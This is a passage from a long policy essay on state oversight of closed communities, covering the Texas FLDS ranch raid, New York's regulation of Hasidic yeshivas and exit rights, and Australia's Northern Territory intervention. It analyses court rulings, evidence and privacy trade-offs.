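The courts counted 468 children, while the agency later counted 439. *The Texas Mis-Step*, by the law professor Jessica Dixon Weaver, attributes most of the difference to 26 young-looking adults whom caseworkers had mistaken for minors. The same mistake distorted the evidence. Officials had said 31 of 53 girls aged 14 to 17 were pregnant or mothers, but 26 of the 53 turned out to be adults, according to WWRN's *Child abuse, neglect said widespread in FLDS polygamous sect*.

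### Beliefs and emergencies

Texas law let a judge keep the children in state custody only if there was a danger to their physical health or safety, the need to remove them was urgent, and officials had made reasonable efforts to avoid removing them. The 38 mothers argued that the state had shown none of this for their 126 children, at least 117 of whom were under 13.

The Texas Court of Appeals, in *In re Sara Steed* (2008), agreed with them. The state had identified twenty women and girls who had become pregnant between the ages of 13 and 17, but fifteen were now adults and none of the other five was a daughter of the 38 mothers. For the remaining children, the state relied on the community's "pervasive belief system", which it said groomed boys to become abusers and girls to accept abuse. Its lead investigator argued that even babies were unsafe because the people around them considered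 early motherhood a blessing.

The appeals court replied that a belief does not by itself put a child in physical danger, though imposing it on a particular child may. The state had no evidence that any of these mothers would let a daughter marry underage, and its own witnesses admitted that members disagreed about the right age. The court did not consider a danger that might arise years later to be urgent. It also rejected the state's claim that the whole ranch was one household, which would have made the abuse of one girl grounds for removing every child. It found that officials had not tried to learn whether a milder measure would work.

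The Texas Supreme Court, in *In re Texas Department of Family and Protective Services*, upheld the decision and listed some milder measures. A judge could order a suspected abuser out of a child's home, forbid a family to take the child out of the area, or issue orders to help the investigation.

This reasoning is hard to fault when applied to a two-year-old boy, because the danger the state described on the ranch began at puberty. Weaver notes that the state's expert, the psychiatrist Bruce Perry, admitted that removal was probably worse for children under five than life on the ranch. German courts also treated parents' beliefs as evidence in the Twelve Tribes case, but toddlers there faced immediate danger because the community caned very young children.

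In a separate opinion in the same case, Justice Harriet O'Neill, joined by two other justices, would have left the pubescent girls in state custody. She agreed that the state had no grounds to keep the boys and younger girls. But records from the ranch listed pregnant wives aged 15 and 16, and residents had told caseworkers that no girl was too young to marry. A religious leader decided when each girl married and to whom. Even the families' expert said that the sect considered a girl eligible for marriage once she had begun to menstruate.

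O'Neill also doubted that milder measures were possible. Officials could not get an order against a suspected abuser without knowing who he was. Children had refused to give their birth dates or say who lived with them, and some had lied repeatedly about their names. One mother had claimed four children as hers and later denied it. Someone had shredded documents just before the officials arrived.

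O'Neill's argument is persuasive for these girls. It still relies on evidence about a group, but only a narrow group of girls at or near the age when the community married girls off. It also shows that a community can defeat a demand for individual evidence by hiding who is related to whom. The chemical weapons treaty addresses a similar problem by requiring a state that withholds access to answer the suspicion in another way. A judge could likewise require families to identify a girl and the adults she lives with before ending the state's supervision of her.

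The state made its position worse by presenting one case for everybody. Weaver argues that it should have filed cases family by family and asked for more time and more judges. Many cases would have failed, but the girls most at risk might have stayed in care. The agency eventually investigated 146 families. At two hours per family, one judge would have needed about 37 eight-hour days to hear the cases, far more than the 14 days the law allowed. Five judges could have finished in just over seven days.

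### What the agency found

In December 2008 the agency reported that 12 girls had entered underage marriages between 2004 and 2006, when they were 12 to 15 years old. Seven had since had children. The 12 made up more than a quarter of the 43 girls aged 12 to 17 whom the agency had taken from the ranch. The agency classed another 262 children as neglected because their parents had left them in families or households where someone was sexually abusing another child. In all, it found abuse or neglect in 91 of the 146 families, according to the Deseret News.

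The finding about the 12 girls is the stronger one, and criminal trials later supported parts of it. The neglect figure came from an agency defending its own raid, and the agency defined neglect broadly enough to include a baby whose teenage sister had married. The Austin American-Statesman's *State releases final report; says 275 children harmed* (2009) puts the number of neglected children at 263 and reports that the agency, citing confidentiality, did not explain how it reached its conclusion about each child. Officials had also suggested that 41 children with old fractures might be victims of violence, but the agency reported no evidence of physical abuse in 388 cases and reached no conclusion in 11.

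In a seven-page reply, the community called the findings "as false and fraudulent as the original hoax telephone call", the Associated Press reported. It described the raid as a "fishing expedition" that had traumatised hundreds of people, desecrated the temple and reduced a self-sufficient community to poverty, according to Adams (2008), in *Polygamous Sect Blasts Texas Report*. Its spokesman, Willie Jessop, said officials had wrongly assumed that marriage meant sex, a claim that is hard to believe given the seven young mothers. The community also objected that it had no chance to answer the findings in court, which is a fair complaint because the findings had not been tested there. Soon after the raid, the church said it would no longer allow underage marriages.

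Texas removed about 37 children for every girl it later found to have been in an underage marriage. If it had removed only the girls aged 12 to 17, it would have taken between three and four for every such girl. The operation had cost nearly $12.5 million by the end of 2008. By 2012 the total was close to $20 million, including more than $4.5 million for prosecutions, as Weber (2012) reports in *APNewsBreak*.

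### Convictions that began with a lie

A grand jury indicted twelve men. The Texas Tribune (2009) reported that at the first trial, in 2009, prosecutors used genetic evidence to argue that the defendant had fathered a 16-year-old girl's child. In 2011 a jury convicted the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, of sexually assaulting girls aged 12 and 15, and he received a life sentence. By the end of March 2012 prosecutors had convicted eleven men, all of whom went to prison.

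Ten of the defendants tried to exclude the evidence found at the ranch. One of them, Michael Emack, had pleaded no contest to sexually assaulting a child and was serving seven years. His lawyers argued that the police had entered because of a false call and that everything they found was tainted.

Jones and his colleagues rejected the appeal without deciding whether the first search was lawful. The documents used against Emack came from the second search, which had its own warrant. The application for that warrant cited the girls' statements to caseworkers and information from a former FLDS member whom the sheriff had found reliable more than twenty times. The judges thought this was enough to justify the warrant, even without anything the police had seen during the first search. Emack could not challenge the interviews because any privacy they invaded belonged to the girls.

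He also complained that the second application left out that Sarah was missing and that Barlow was in Arizona. The judges accepted the trial court's finding that the Ranger had not omitted these facts deliberately or recklessly. The Texas Court of Appeals (2012) upheld another conviction after hearing similar arguments.

It would be strange to free a man who had abused a child because a stranger in another state had lied to the police, but the ruling also gives an enforcer little reason to limit its questions. The caseworkers had permission to see one girl and her baby but questioned dozens, and the men the state then prosecuted had no right to object. In a closed community, an enforcer will often learn of one person's crimes by questioning someone else. If courts will not exclude the evidence, the people questioned need another remedy, such as compensation or an independent review of why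 the enforcer widened its search.

The search also collected much more than proof of underage marriage. An inquiry into one man's treatment of his wife gave the state an archive of the whole community. Investigators took nearly 1,000 boxes of physical evidence and 6 terabytes of digital files, including religious records, according to the Baylor Lariat (2012).

### Who calls and who stays silent

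The main advantage of waiting for complaints is that most communities never see an inspector. An enforcer needs no cameras or regular visits, and it can concentrate its staff on places where someone has reported a problem. But the method depends on a person who knows about the breach, wants it to stop and has a way to report it. Younger children rarely meet all three conditions. Even those able to complain may not do so. For example, states have never used their right to request challenge inspections for chemical weapons.

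The marriages that the agency later confirmed at the ranch had all taken place by July 2006. None of the 12 girls made the complaint that led to the raid. Weaver adds that none of the pregnant girls or young mothers accused anyone of abuse, even when caseworkers asked. Enforcement that relied on complaints uncovered these marriages only because a stranger made a false complaint that resembled what had happened there.

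That kind of luck cannot justify acting on every rumour. Hoaxers may target communities that the public already distrusts, some of which will be harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 communities seriously harm children. Genuine callers report 10 of the 50, and false callers accuse 10 of the other 950. If the enforcer enters all 20 accused communities, half of them are innocent, and it misses 40 harmful ones among the 980 it leaves alone. If reporting became safe enough for genuine callers to report 40 of the 50, and the number of false calls stayed the same, four-fifths of the visits would be justified. Helping real victims to report therefore also makes the average complaint more likely to be true.

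The damage from a false call depends on what the enforcer does next. If caseworkers had looked for Sarah, talked to a few girls privately and gone back to a judge with what they heard, the hoax would have done the community little harm beyond an unpleasant night.

### Checking a complaint before acting on it

Texas officials who removed a child without a court order, based on someone else's report, already had to corroborate the report with facts they knew personally. But the first search rested largely on the calls. Emack's lawyer told the appeals court that investigators had not checked whether a Sarah Barlow existed, and that a shelter worker had given the caller "multiple-choice options" for her husband's name, according to ABC13's *Texas*, an account of the hearing. If so, Dale Barlow's criminal record was weak support for her story, since his name may not have come from her. A call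 to his probation officer could have been more useful.

The caller had blocked her number, but that was weak evidence of a hoax. The sheriff said that people on the ranch usually did the same, and a frightened girl has as much reason to hide her number as a hoaxer does.

Corroboration can also be faked. In Houston, a woman's false emergency calls led to a deadly police raid, and investigators found that an officer had obtained the warrant by lying about a drug purchase, Courthouse News reports. Whoever authorises a search therefore needs a way to test the supporting evidence. Texas law on unverified tips remains unsettled. In February 2026 the state's highest criminal court took up whether such a tip can justify searching a suspect's phone, according to the Texas State Prosecuting Attorney (2026).

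Checking a report takes time, and a real victim may be harmed before the checks are finished. Texas Public Radio (2025) counted 148 children who died from abuse or neglect over six years while an investigation was open or the state was providing services. The Pulitzer Center described one case in which investigators wanted to remove a boy from his father's care, but state lawyers declined to follow through and the boy died. These deaths show that demanding more evidence can leave a child in fatal danger. They do not prove that Texas should remove children more readily, because the count leaves out families who stayed together safely. The best compromise is to let a weak report justify a quick, small step, such as seeing the named child alone that day, and to require stronger evidence for each larger step.

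Individual warrants would put those steps under a judge's control. A report about Sarah would justify looking for her. If another girl then described her own marriage, officials could seek an order covering her, her husband and the people she lived with. Communal living complicates this, because one company owned the whole ranch and a single warrant covered every building. A judge could still consider each family or house separately, as the appeals court did when it refused to treat the ranch as one household.

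Complainants also need a safe way to speak. During the raid, a caseworker asked a girl her age in front of her husband. She looked at him, he told her she was eighteen, and she repeated it. Weaver points out that San Angelo had a centre for interviewing children that the caseworkers did not use. It would also help to separate confidential reports from anonymous ones. With a confidential report, the community does not know who is speaking but officials do, so they can judge the source's record, as the sheriff did with the former member. The agency later gave classes on sexual abuse and marriage law to 63 girls aged 10 to 17, some of whom may have learned there that they had something to report.

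Penalties for false reports are easier to impose than they once were, because investigators can often trace a call. In Colorado, they traced an anonymous accusation of child abuse against a city councillor to the caller's mobile phone, and the caller went to prison, according to Westword's *Woman Sentenced for False Claims About Aurora City Councilmember*. In January 2010 a Colorado judge gave the woman suspected of the ranch calls only a deferred sentence and 45 days in jail, which she had already served, for an unrelated false report. Texas had not charged her by then, WWRN's *Probe continues into phone call that triggered raid on YFZ Ranch* says. She had used at least nine identities in her calls, and her lawyer said she had multiple personality disorder.

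None of these cases shows that punishment prevents hoaxes. The Houston caller said she had not been in her right mind, and a man in Kansas City who made a false emergency call about a woman who was leaving him told investigators he had been drinking, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. People in such a state are unlikely to weigh the penalty, but a girl on a guarded ranch might weigh it carefully, especially if she doubted that anyone would believe her. The penalty should therefore apply only to callers who know their reports are false.

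## Hasidic schools in New York: what a right to leave requires

In Texas, officials who went looking for one girl ended up examining the marriages, beliefs and family ties of a whole community. An enforcer could avoid most of this if it only had to guarantee that members could leave. It would step in when someone was stopping a member from leaving, and otherwise assume that those who stayed accepted the rules. Whether that is enough depends on what the right to leave includes. In New York, where many Hasidic Jewish schools teach boys little English or mathematics, the debate over the freedom to leave now centers on what the schools teach.

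### Formal and realistic exit

Kukathas's right of exit is formal, meaning that nobody may stop a member from leaving, but nobody has to make leaving possible. The law professor Rothschild (2025) notes in *The Right to Exit Religion* that for Kukathas, people have this right even if they know of no other way of life. Courts can protect a formal right without learning much about the community. In 2022, a California appeals court released former Scientologists from an agreement to take all future disputes to Scientology's own tribunals, because the agreement would have bound them to a faith they had a constitutional right to leave. The judges could decide this by reading the contract, without investigating the church.

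The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied to such views in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), arguing that a formal right to leave can be of least use to the people who most need it. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry early and grow up expecting to serve a husband and children. By the time a woman is old enough to leave, she may have no means of earning a living and may hardly be able to imagine living elsewhere.

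Another philosopher, Daniel Weinstock, doubts that staying shows consent. A woman may hate some of her community's rules and stay because everyone she loves lives under them. Her choice shows that she prefers staying to leaving, but not that she agrees to each rule. This objection applies even to well-educated adults, so improving schools would not fully resolve it.

Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, agrees that a formal right to leave can be useless in practice. But she thinks the usual remedies, such as redistributing a group's property or teaching its children to question their upbringing, may leave the group with little culture of its own. She would keep exit rights narrow and focus on "entrance paths", which help adults who leave to find work, companionship and a place in civic life, much as governments help legal immigrants. She has in mind people like the "lost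 boys" of the FLDS, young men who left the sect or were expelled by its leader, many of whom then struggled with drugs and unemployment. A programme for them could run without inspectors entering the community.

### What the Amish case decided

The best-known American case on religious schooling is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). The Old Order Amish, a Protestant group who live apart from modern society, accepted school only through the eighth grade, which children finish at about 14. Wisconsin convicted some Amish parents for refusing to send their 14- and 15-year-olds to high school, but the Supreme Court sided with the parents. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that practical training at home prepared these children well for Amish life, and that compulsory high school threatened the community's survival.

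Rothschild finds a right to exit religion in the same decision. Wisconsin had argued that some children would leave the Amish and need an education. The Court accepted this but thought two more years of school would add little, because the children already learned reading, writing and arithmetic. Justice Byron White, joined by two colleagues, wrote that it would be a "very different case" if parents refused all schooling, since some children might want to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists. Justice William Douglas would have exempted only the family whose daughter had testified that she shared her parents' beliefs. Rothschild concludes that four of the seven justices made their votes depend on the children's ability to leave. On his reading, a state may excuse a community from its school laws only if the children still get a basic secular education.

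Other judges can reasonably reject this reading. White and his colleagues also joined Burger's opinion, in which he warned that if a state could "save" children from their parents through extra schooling, it would largely decide their religious future. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court relied on *Yoder* to support parents who wanted to keep their children out of lessons with LGBTQ-inclusive storybooks. It held that *Yoder* states a general principle and did not make a special exception for the Amish. Rothschild complains that the Court ignored what *Yoder* says about children when it revived the part about parents. He also concedes that no education is neutral, because one that equips a child to leave favours the world she would enter.

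### What investigators found

Hasidism is a Jewish religious movement that began in eighteenth-century Eastern Europe. Most of its American followers live in close-knit districts in and around New York City, and their leaders forbid television, the internet and secular books. About 100,000 children attend more than 200 Hasidic schools, or yeshivas, in New York State, according to Rothschild, who went through the system.

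State law requires full-time instruction for every child from 6 to 16. Parents may choose a private school, but its teaching must be "at least substantially equivalent" to that of the local public schools. Parents are responsible for complying and in theory risk a neglect case, a fine or prison if they don't.

Rothschild interviewed more than twenty members and volunteers of Footsteps, an organisation that helps people leave ultra-Orthodox communities. They said that boys aged 7 to 13 had secular lessons four days a week, for 45 to 90 minutes at the end of a school day of up to ten hours. Many of the teachers barely knew English. *The New York Times* reported similar gaps in 2022 after interviewing more than 275 people. In June 2023 the city concluded that 18 schools were breaking the law, and that five more complied only through their links with state-approved high school programmes.

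The city had taken eight years to reach this conclusion. Rothschild cites a report by the city's Department of Investigation, which said that Mayor Bill de Blasio had known of a delay meant partly to help him keep control of the city's schools. Hasidic communities tend to vote as a bloc, and few politicians want to offend them, a reluctance that closer observation would have done little to change.

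Hasidic leaders reject the charge of ignorance. They objected that the state's proposed rules ignored the educational value of religious study, and the Satmar leader Aaron Teitelbaum wrote that his people had a duty to rebuild what the Holocaust destroyed. Years of close argument over religious texts surely train the mind, but much of the teaching is in Yiddish, and a graduate who wants a job outside the community will need to read English.

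### Rules without a penalty

In September 2022 the state brought in regulations that let a private school prove equivalence in several ways, such as accreditation by an approved body. Otherwise the local school authority would review it every seven years, and the state's education commissioner would make the final decision on many yeshivas. A school that fell short would get time and help to improve. If it still failed, it would no longer count as satisfying the law.

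Schools and parents' groups challenged the last of these rules, and New York's highest court upheld it on 18 June 2025. In *Matter of Parents for Educ. & Religious Liberty in Schs. v. Young*, Judge Rivera (2025) reasoned that the rule merely stated the consequence of failing the test. She added that it neither made parents withdraw their children nor authorised the state to close a school, and that parents had to work out for themselves how to comply. She considered only what these particular provisions do, but Rothschild and many others took her to mean that the state has no power at all to force withdrawals or close schools.

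By then the legislature had made the standard easier to meet. An amendment in the state budget of May 2025 offers seven ways to show equivalence. A school can get accreditation from a private body whose reviewers include the leaders of similar schools. It can also give an exam approved by at least three states and use the results to "seek to improve". Rothschild reads this to mean that a school can comply even if its pupils fail.

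That same month, New York City told parents at six schools that services there would end on 30 June and their children would have to go elsewhere. Agudath Israel, an ultra-Orthodox organisation that had lobbied for the amendment, reports that a trial court later let the six schools use the new options. After a judge gave three Brooklyn yeshivas temporary protection, a state spokesman complained that the yeshivas had refused to cooperate for almost a decade, according to BK Reader.

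Four current and recent pupils sued the state in September 2025 on behalf of 100,000 others, as Bloomberg Law's *NY Sued Over Rollback of Stricter Standards for Private Schools* (2025) reports. They argue that the amendment denies them the sound basic education that the state constitution promises. In their *Proposed Brief of Parents for Educational And Religious Liberty in Schools* (2026), two groups that support the schools, Parents for Educational and Religious Liberty in Schools and Torah Umesorah, asked the court to dismiss the case.

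At a hearing in April 2026, Justice Katherine Levine worried that applying this promise to private schools would let education officials go into religious schools and do whatever they want, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Yeshiva Regulation Row Could ‘Open Flood Gates,’ Judge Says* (2026). Five days later she indicated that her decision might instead depend on the pupils' right to due process, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Yeshiva Regulation Row Hinges on Students’ Due Process Rights* (2026). Her worry is reasonable, but a court could limit what officials may ask of schools by defining a basic education narrowly.

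The education department has proposed to deny state student grants to graduates of schools that have no state finding of equivalence or that rely on the new options. *CHUTZPAH* (2026), a furious attack on the plan from the community news site The Yeshiva World, calls it discriminatory. The plan would put pressure on the schools, but it would also punish students for what their schools failed to teach. A young man who had taught himself enough algebra to get into college could lose his grant because his school had never taught him any. Ben-Porath would want the state to help students like him instead.

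### Custody orders that follow a parent out

For a parent, the worst consequence of leaving may be losing a child. Hasidic schools set rules for the home as well as the classroom, and may expel a child whose parents break them. Rothschild describes a mother he calls Reva, who left a Hasidic community in Monsey, north of New York City. A family court first gave her sole custody of her two daughters and joint custody of her son. Then the boy told other pupils that she had taken him to the cinema and that she owned a tablet and a cat. The principal threatened to expel him unless his unsupervised visits with her stopped. The court ended his overnight stays with her, partly because it thought expulsion would harm him.

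Rothschild's account comes from a brief he wrote supporting the mother's appeal, so it gives her side. But other cases show the same reasoning. In 2019 a judge found that a 13-year-old boy's yeshiva left out many legally required subjects, but kept him there for the sake of stability. The judge also ordered the boy's mother not to expose him to anything that violated the "rules, practices, traditions and culture" of his Hasidic faith. An appeals court upheld the custody decision in 2021.

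New York's appeals courts have held that a judge may not order a parent to be religious, but they still allow a judge to order a parent to follow a religious school's rules while the child is at home. When those rules require a kosher kitchen or Sabbath observance, the two kinds of order are hard to tell apart.

The judges face a difficulty, because a boy who has studied mostly in Yiddish may suffer if he suddenly has to change schools. But if a threat of expulsion can decide a custody case, schools have a strong incentive to make one. Rothschild tentatively suggests giving both parents an equal say over schooling. Each could choose for half of the children, or a panel of three arbitrators could decide.

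In these cases the community monitors a mother through her child after she has left, and the court acts on what the school reports. Ending such orders would make leaving easier without anyone having to inspect a community.

### Who leaves and what it costs them

Amish teenagers go through *rumspringa*, a period of relative freedom that begins at about 16, before they decide whether to seek baptism. Donald Kraybill, a leading scholar of the Amish, wrote in 2001 that more than 90 per cent join the church. He thought this was probably because their upbringing and the people around them steer them towards it. In *Consenting Adults?* (2005), a work of political theory, Steven Mazie doubted that *rumspringa* alone is enough to make the decision a free one. The Amish generally shun people who leave after baptism but not those who never join, so people lose least by leaving when they are young and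 have the least experience of life outside.

A community can have a high retention rate because its young people want to stay or because those who want to leave can't. If 10 per cent leave, it could be that 12.5 per cent wanted to and four in five of them managed it, or that half wanted to and only one in five of them did. Researchers often estimate Amish retention from church directories, which list families and their grown children. The directories can show who joined the church, but not who would have preferred to leave.

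The evidence for the Hasidim comes mainly from interviews. One man told Rothschild that he was qualified only for unskilled work and became a dishwasher. Another needed years to prepare for a high school equivalency exam because he had never learned long division. A third said it was "like being an immigrant in your own country". Some families also cut off relatives who leave.

The interviewees had all come into contact with Footsteps, and Rothschild gathered their accounts for a brief supporting a legal challenge to the looser rules for yeshivas. People who left easily may never have needed the organisation, and those who found leaving impossible are still in the community. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

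The women Rothschild interviewed had a much easier time outside the community than the men. Some found work as receptionists, and it was not unusual for them to finish college, whereas the men typically either never enrolled or dropped out. Hasidic girls are not allowed to study most of the religious texts that fill the boys' day, so a typical girls' elementary school teaches secular subjects for three hours every afternoon. Rothschild suggests that about a fifth-grade level of literacy and science might make the difference, though he says much more research is needed.

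Hasidic girls get more secular schooling than boys, the opposite of the gap Okin describes, but her point about marriage still applies. According to Rothschild, Hasidic women often marry by 17 and start having children at once, and the community forbids them to drive. Women who leave despite these obstacles may be unusually determined, which could explain part of their success.

### What an enforcer would need to know

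An enforcer can protect a formal right to leave with little monitoring. It can wait for someone to complain that others are preventing her from leaving, and it has no reason to ask how the community lives. Protecting a realistic right to leave requires knowing much more about the community, because most of the obstacles are part of ordinary life inside it.

| Obstacle to leaving | What a full check would examine | Lighter measure |
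|---|---|---|
| Poor schooling | Timetables, teachers and lessons | Common examinations |
| Ignorance of other ways to live | What children read and hear | A private talk with an outsider |
| No money | The community's accounts and property | A public grant |
| Fear of losing one's children | Pressure from relatives and schools | Custody rules that ignore threats of expulsion |
| Loss of family and friends | Private relationships | Contact with others who have left |

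A full check on whether members are free to leave could extend to their claims on communal property. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada refused a share of a Hutterite colony's assets to members whom the colony had expelled for joining another church. To give them a fair share, someone would have had to value the colony's land and machinery and decide what each man's work had been worth. A fixed public grant to people who leave would avoid this, but taxpayers would have to pay for it.

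Common examinations are the most promising way to check schooling. A reading test reveals little about a school beyond how well its pupils read, and it need not cover every child. Suppose an enforcer tests 100 randomly chosen 13-year-olds from a large group of schools, and 30 of them can read a simple page of English. The true share is very likely between 21 and 39 per cent, precise enough to show a serious problem without sending an official into a classroom. The test should set a low standard, close to what White called the basic tools of literacy, so that it is not used to impose the majority's whole curriculum.

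A test of this kind works only if the enforcer chooses it and a bad result has consequences. New York's amendment is weak on both counts. An enforcer could respond to a bad result by offering English lessons outside the school, and send inspectors only if the next results were no better. Inspectors would then never visit most communities, though they would often visit a few that resisted.

Test scores are also less sensitive than an inspector's notes if disclosed. The Jewish Press (2026), a newspaper, reports that it won a nearly seven-year court fight for government records on the oversight of yeshivas. Publishing such records helps the public judge the officials, but a school that expects a newspaper to report on an inspection will probably show the inspector less.

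An outside interview would address another obstacle, ignorance of the alternatives. Every young person could spend an hour alone with an outsider at 16, before most of them marry. If New York's 100,000 Hasidic pupils were spread evenly over 12 or 13 school years, about 8,000 would turn 16 each year, enough work for five full-time interviewers. The interview must be private. In *Yoder*, the girl whose views Douglas relied on had answered leading questions in open court in front of her family's minister, and the law professor Emily Buss thinks her testimony probably meant little. Like the teacher in UniGov's class, the interviewer would only describe the alternatives and explain how to get in touch later, without asking whether the young person wants to leave.

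Grants require the state to know the least. It could offer English lessons, housing and college money to any adult with a poor education, so that nobody had to prove they had left or reveal that they were thinking about it. Legal aid would help too, because the community often pays the lawyers of the parent who stays. But grants reach people late. Ben-Porath would help adults and leave the community's children alone, whereas the men Rothschild interviewed lacked skills and knowledge that schools normally teach before the age of 12. A man of 25 with three children can still learn to read English and do long division, but it may take him years while he also has to earn a living.

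## The Northern Territory intervention: a community's claim not to be watched

In June 2007 the Australian government announced an emergency response to child sexual abuse in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory. Many of these communities stood on Aboriginal-owned land and ran their own councils. The measures, known as the intervention, applied to more than 500 communities and about 45,500 Aboriginal people, the large majority of whom had harmed nobody. A right to leave is little help to people who want to stay on their own land. They objected to how the state treated the community as a whole, and partly to being watched.

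### From inquiry to emergency

In May 2006 a Crown prosecutor, Nanette Rogers, alleged that sexual abuse and neglect of children were widespread in the Northern Territory's Aboriginal communities. The Territory government set up an inquiry under Rex Wild, a barrister, and Pat Anderson, an Aboriginal health advocate, who visited 45 communities. They found that abuse was serious, widespread and often unreported. The NT Board of Inquiry's *Ampe Akelyernemane Meke Mekarle "Little Children are Sacred"* (2007) made 97 recommendations, which included better schooling, more family support, less alcohol and better policing. Wild and Anderson began by asking the Territory and federal governments to consult Aboriginal people about any measures they took.

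The national government announced its own plan six days after the report came out. According to *The situation of indigenous peoples in Australia* (2010), by UN Special Rapporteur James Anaya, the government consulted no Aboriginal people in the Territory before passing the laws. Opposition parties saw the drafts less than 24 hours before the government introduced them. Wild later told NITV News (2017) that the government had seized on the report for political reasons and largely ignored its main recommendations.

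| Measure | What it let officials see or control |
|---|---|
| More police | Crimes that residents reported or officers noticed |
| Child health checks | Children's medical condition |
| Income management | Half of each person's welfare benefits, which could buy only essentials in licensed shops |
| Alcohol and pornography bans | What people owned or brought in, and how they used publicly funded computers |
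| Government business managers | The delivery of community services |
| Special powers for the Australian Crime Commission | Individuals' records, and answers that witnesses had a legal duty to give |

The government also took five-year leases over the land of more than 64 communities without their consent. Large signs at the entrance to each community announced the alcohol and pornography bans, with fines of up to A$74,800.

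Australia's Racial Discrimination Act of 1975 would have blocked the measures, because they applied to areas where almost everyone was Aboriginal. The Act allows "special measures" that help a disadvantaged group, so parliament declared the intervention a special measure. It also suspended the Act's ban on discrimination. The Special Rapporteur objected that special measures normally give such a group extra help, whereas the intervention took rights away from the people it was meant to help.

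Income management shows the problem most clearly. Elsewhere, officials could restrict someone's benefits only after showing neglect, abuse or poor school attendance in that person's case. In the Territory's prescribed areas, the restriction covered everyone on benefits, including people who had no children and had never had trouble with money. Using an address on Aboriginal land to identify neglectful parents produces a false positive rate of 100 per cent among residents, because it flags every innocent person who lives there.

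The health checks were more useful, though officials learned very little from them about sexual abuse, the crime that had prompted them. The government first said the checks would be compulsory for all Aboriginal children, then made them voluntary after doctors objected. By mid-2009 doctors and nurses had examined more than 9,000 children and found a great deal of tooth decay and ear disease. But the checks did not include a forensic examination, and sexual abuse often leaves no physical sign.

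### The search for paedophile rings

Mal Brough, the minister for Indigenous affairs, made the most alarming claim in 2006, when he said on television that everyone in the communities knew who ran the paedophile rings. He abandoned the claim within 24 hours, according to the news website Crikey, but the same programme later broadcast witnesses who supported it.

The Australian Crime Commission, a national intelligence agency, ran a task force on violence and child abuse in Indigenous communities from 2006 to June 2014. The Commission's *Intelligence operations* (2015) explains that it used its coercive powers to get round barriers to information. Its *Question No. 74* (2008), a written answer to a senator, reports widespread allegations of violence, sexual assault and child abuse in every jurisdiction the task force had visited. But the sexual activity with under-age children that it identified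 was "opportunistic", without the planning typical of paedophile grooming. The adults involved included Indigenous and non-Indigenous people, some from outside the communities, according to the Commission's *Question No. 33* (2008).

*NT intervention*, an article in the campaigning newspaper Green Left, reports that the Commission told the *Sydney Morning Herald* in July 2009 that there was no evidence of organised paedophile groups. Unorganised abuse is no less serious, but it is harder for an intelligence agency to trace. Opportunistic abuse within a household leaves much less evidence than a ring, which has members, meetings and messages that an agency can follow.

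Kim Hill, who ran the Northern Land Council, a body representing Aboriginal landowners, asked where the arrests were. According to *Council slams ACC inquiry* (Calacouras, 2009), he criticised two prominent Indigenous figures, Marcia Langton and Warren Mundine, for wanting the Australian Crime Commission to continue its work. The lack of arrests is weak evidence for or against that work. The Commission's *Question No. 50* (2009) states that the task force only gathered intelligence and passed it to the police, and was never meant to lay charges. This made it hard for anyone outside government to judge whether the special powers were worth having.

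The information also had other uses. The Australian Crime Commission says the task force's later results included support for police work on child abuse in two states, three search warrants for fraud investigators, and the disqualification of two people from running an Aboriginal corporation. Fraud against a poor community is a real harm, but residents who had heard that the Commission was looking for child abusers could fairly ask what else it was collecting.

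More recently, federal police went to three remote communities after a review found "very disturbing" levels of child exploitation and online grooming in certain places, according to the Harvey Reporter's *AFP targets abuse in remote NT communities*. The police had also acquired eight dogs that can smell USB sticks and hard drives. A drive full of family photographs smells the same as one full of abuse images, so these dogs are less discriminating than the bomb-sniffing dog in Garfinkel's example, and an officer still has to look at what is on the drive.

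Some politicians called for a royal commission into the sexual abuse of Aboriginal children. SNAICC, the national body for Indigenous children, replied in *Reject calls for a Royal Commission into Aboriginal children* that the politicians had offered no evidence, and that anyone who had some should take it to the authorities. The police review shows that children in certain communities were in danger, but it gives no reason to suspect other communities. It is therefore important that anyone alleging abuse names the place and the evidence.

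### What happened to the children

The responsible government department later counted 45 people convicted of child sexual assault in the affected communities during the five years of the intervention, compared with 25 in the previous five, an increase of four people a year across hundreds of communities. More police should catch more offenders, so the rise may be a benefit. The figures don't show whether abuse became less common, because studies suggest that most sexual abuse of Indigenous children is never disclosed.

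More than two years into the intervention, the Special Rapporteur called the evidence of results "at best ambiguous". He welcomed the new money for housing, health, schools and police. The government reported that women and children felt safer and had better access to food, but he saw no proof that these gains required the discriminatory measures. Jenny Macklin, by then the minister, replied that protecting children came first. The need to protect children is a good reason to act quickly, but it doesn't show that a particular restriction protects them.

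Income management may have harmed some children. The government introduced it in stages, which allowed Mary-Alice Doyle, Stefanie Schurer and Sven Silburn (2022) to compare pregnancies in communities that already had it with pregnancies in communities that did not yet have it. They found that babies exposed to it before birth weighed about 85 grams less on average. They could not establish why, though stress and interrupted payments are plausible causes.

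Parliament restored the Racial Discrimination Act in 2010 and replaced the intervention in 2012 with a milder law, which expired in July 2022. Alcohol bans in many communities and in the camps around Alice Springs lapsed with it. Violence rose, and the Territory reimposed the bans in February 2023. So some of the restrictions had probably been protecting people. Alcohol restrictions also need relatively little surveillance, because a shop can refuse a sale without anyone finding out how the customer's family lives.

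The state still removes large numbers of Aboriginal children from their families. Stanley and Langton (2026), in *Submission to the Inquiry into Care and Protection of Children Legislation Amendment*, report that 786 Aboriginal children were in out-of-home care in the Territory in June 2024. Aboriginal children made up 89 per cent of children in care but 41.9 per cent of the child population, so an Aboriginal child was about 11 times as likely to be in care as another child. These figures measure what the authorities did, so they could reflect more abuse, closer scrutiny of Aboriginal families or a greater readiness to remove their children.

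### Whether a group can have privacy

The Special Rapporteur found that the intervention had impaired rights including privacy. Each person whose records the Crime Commission obtained could individually complain of a loss of privacy. Group privacy is a further claim to be free from outside observation, and it belongs to the group as a whole, not only to its individual members.

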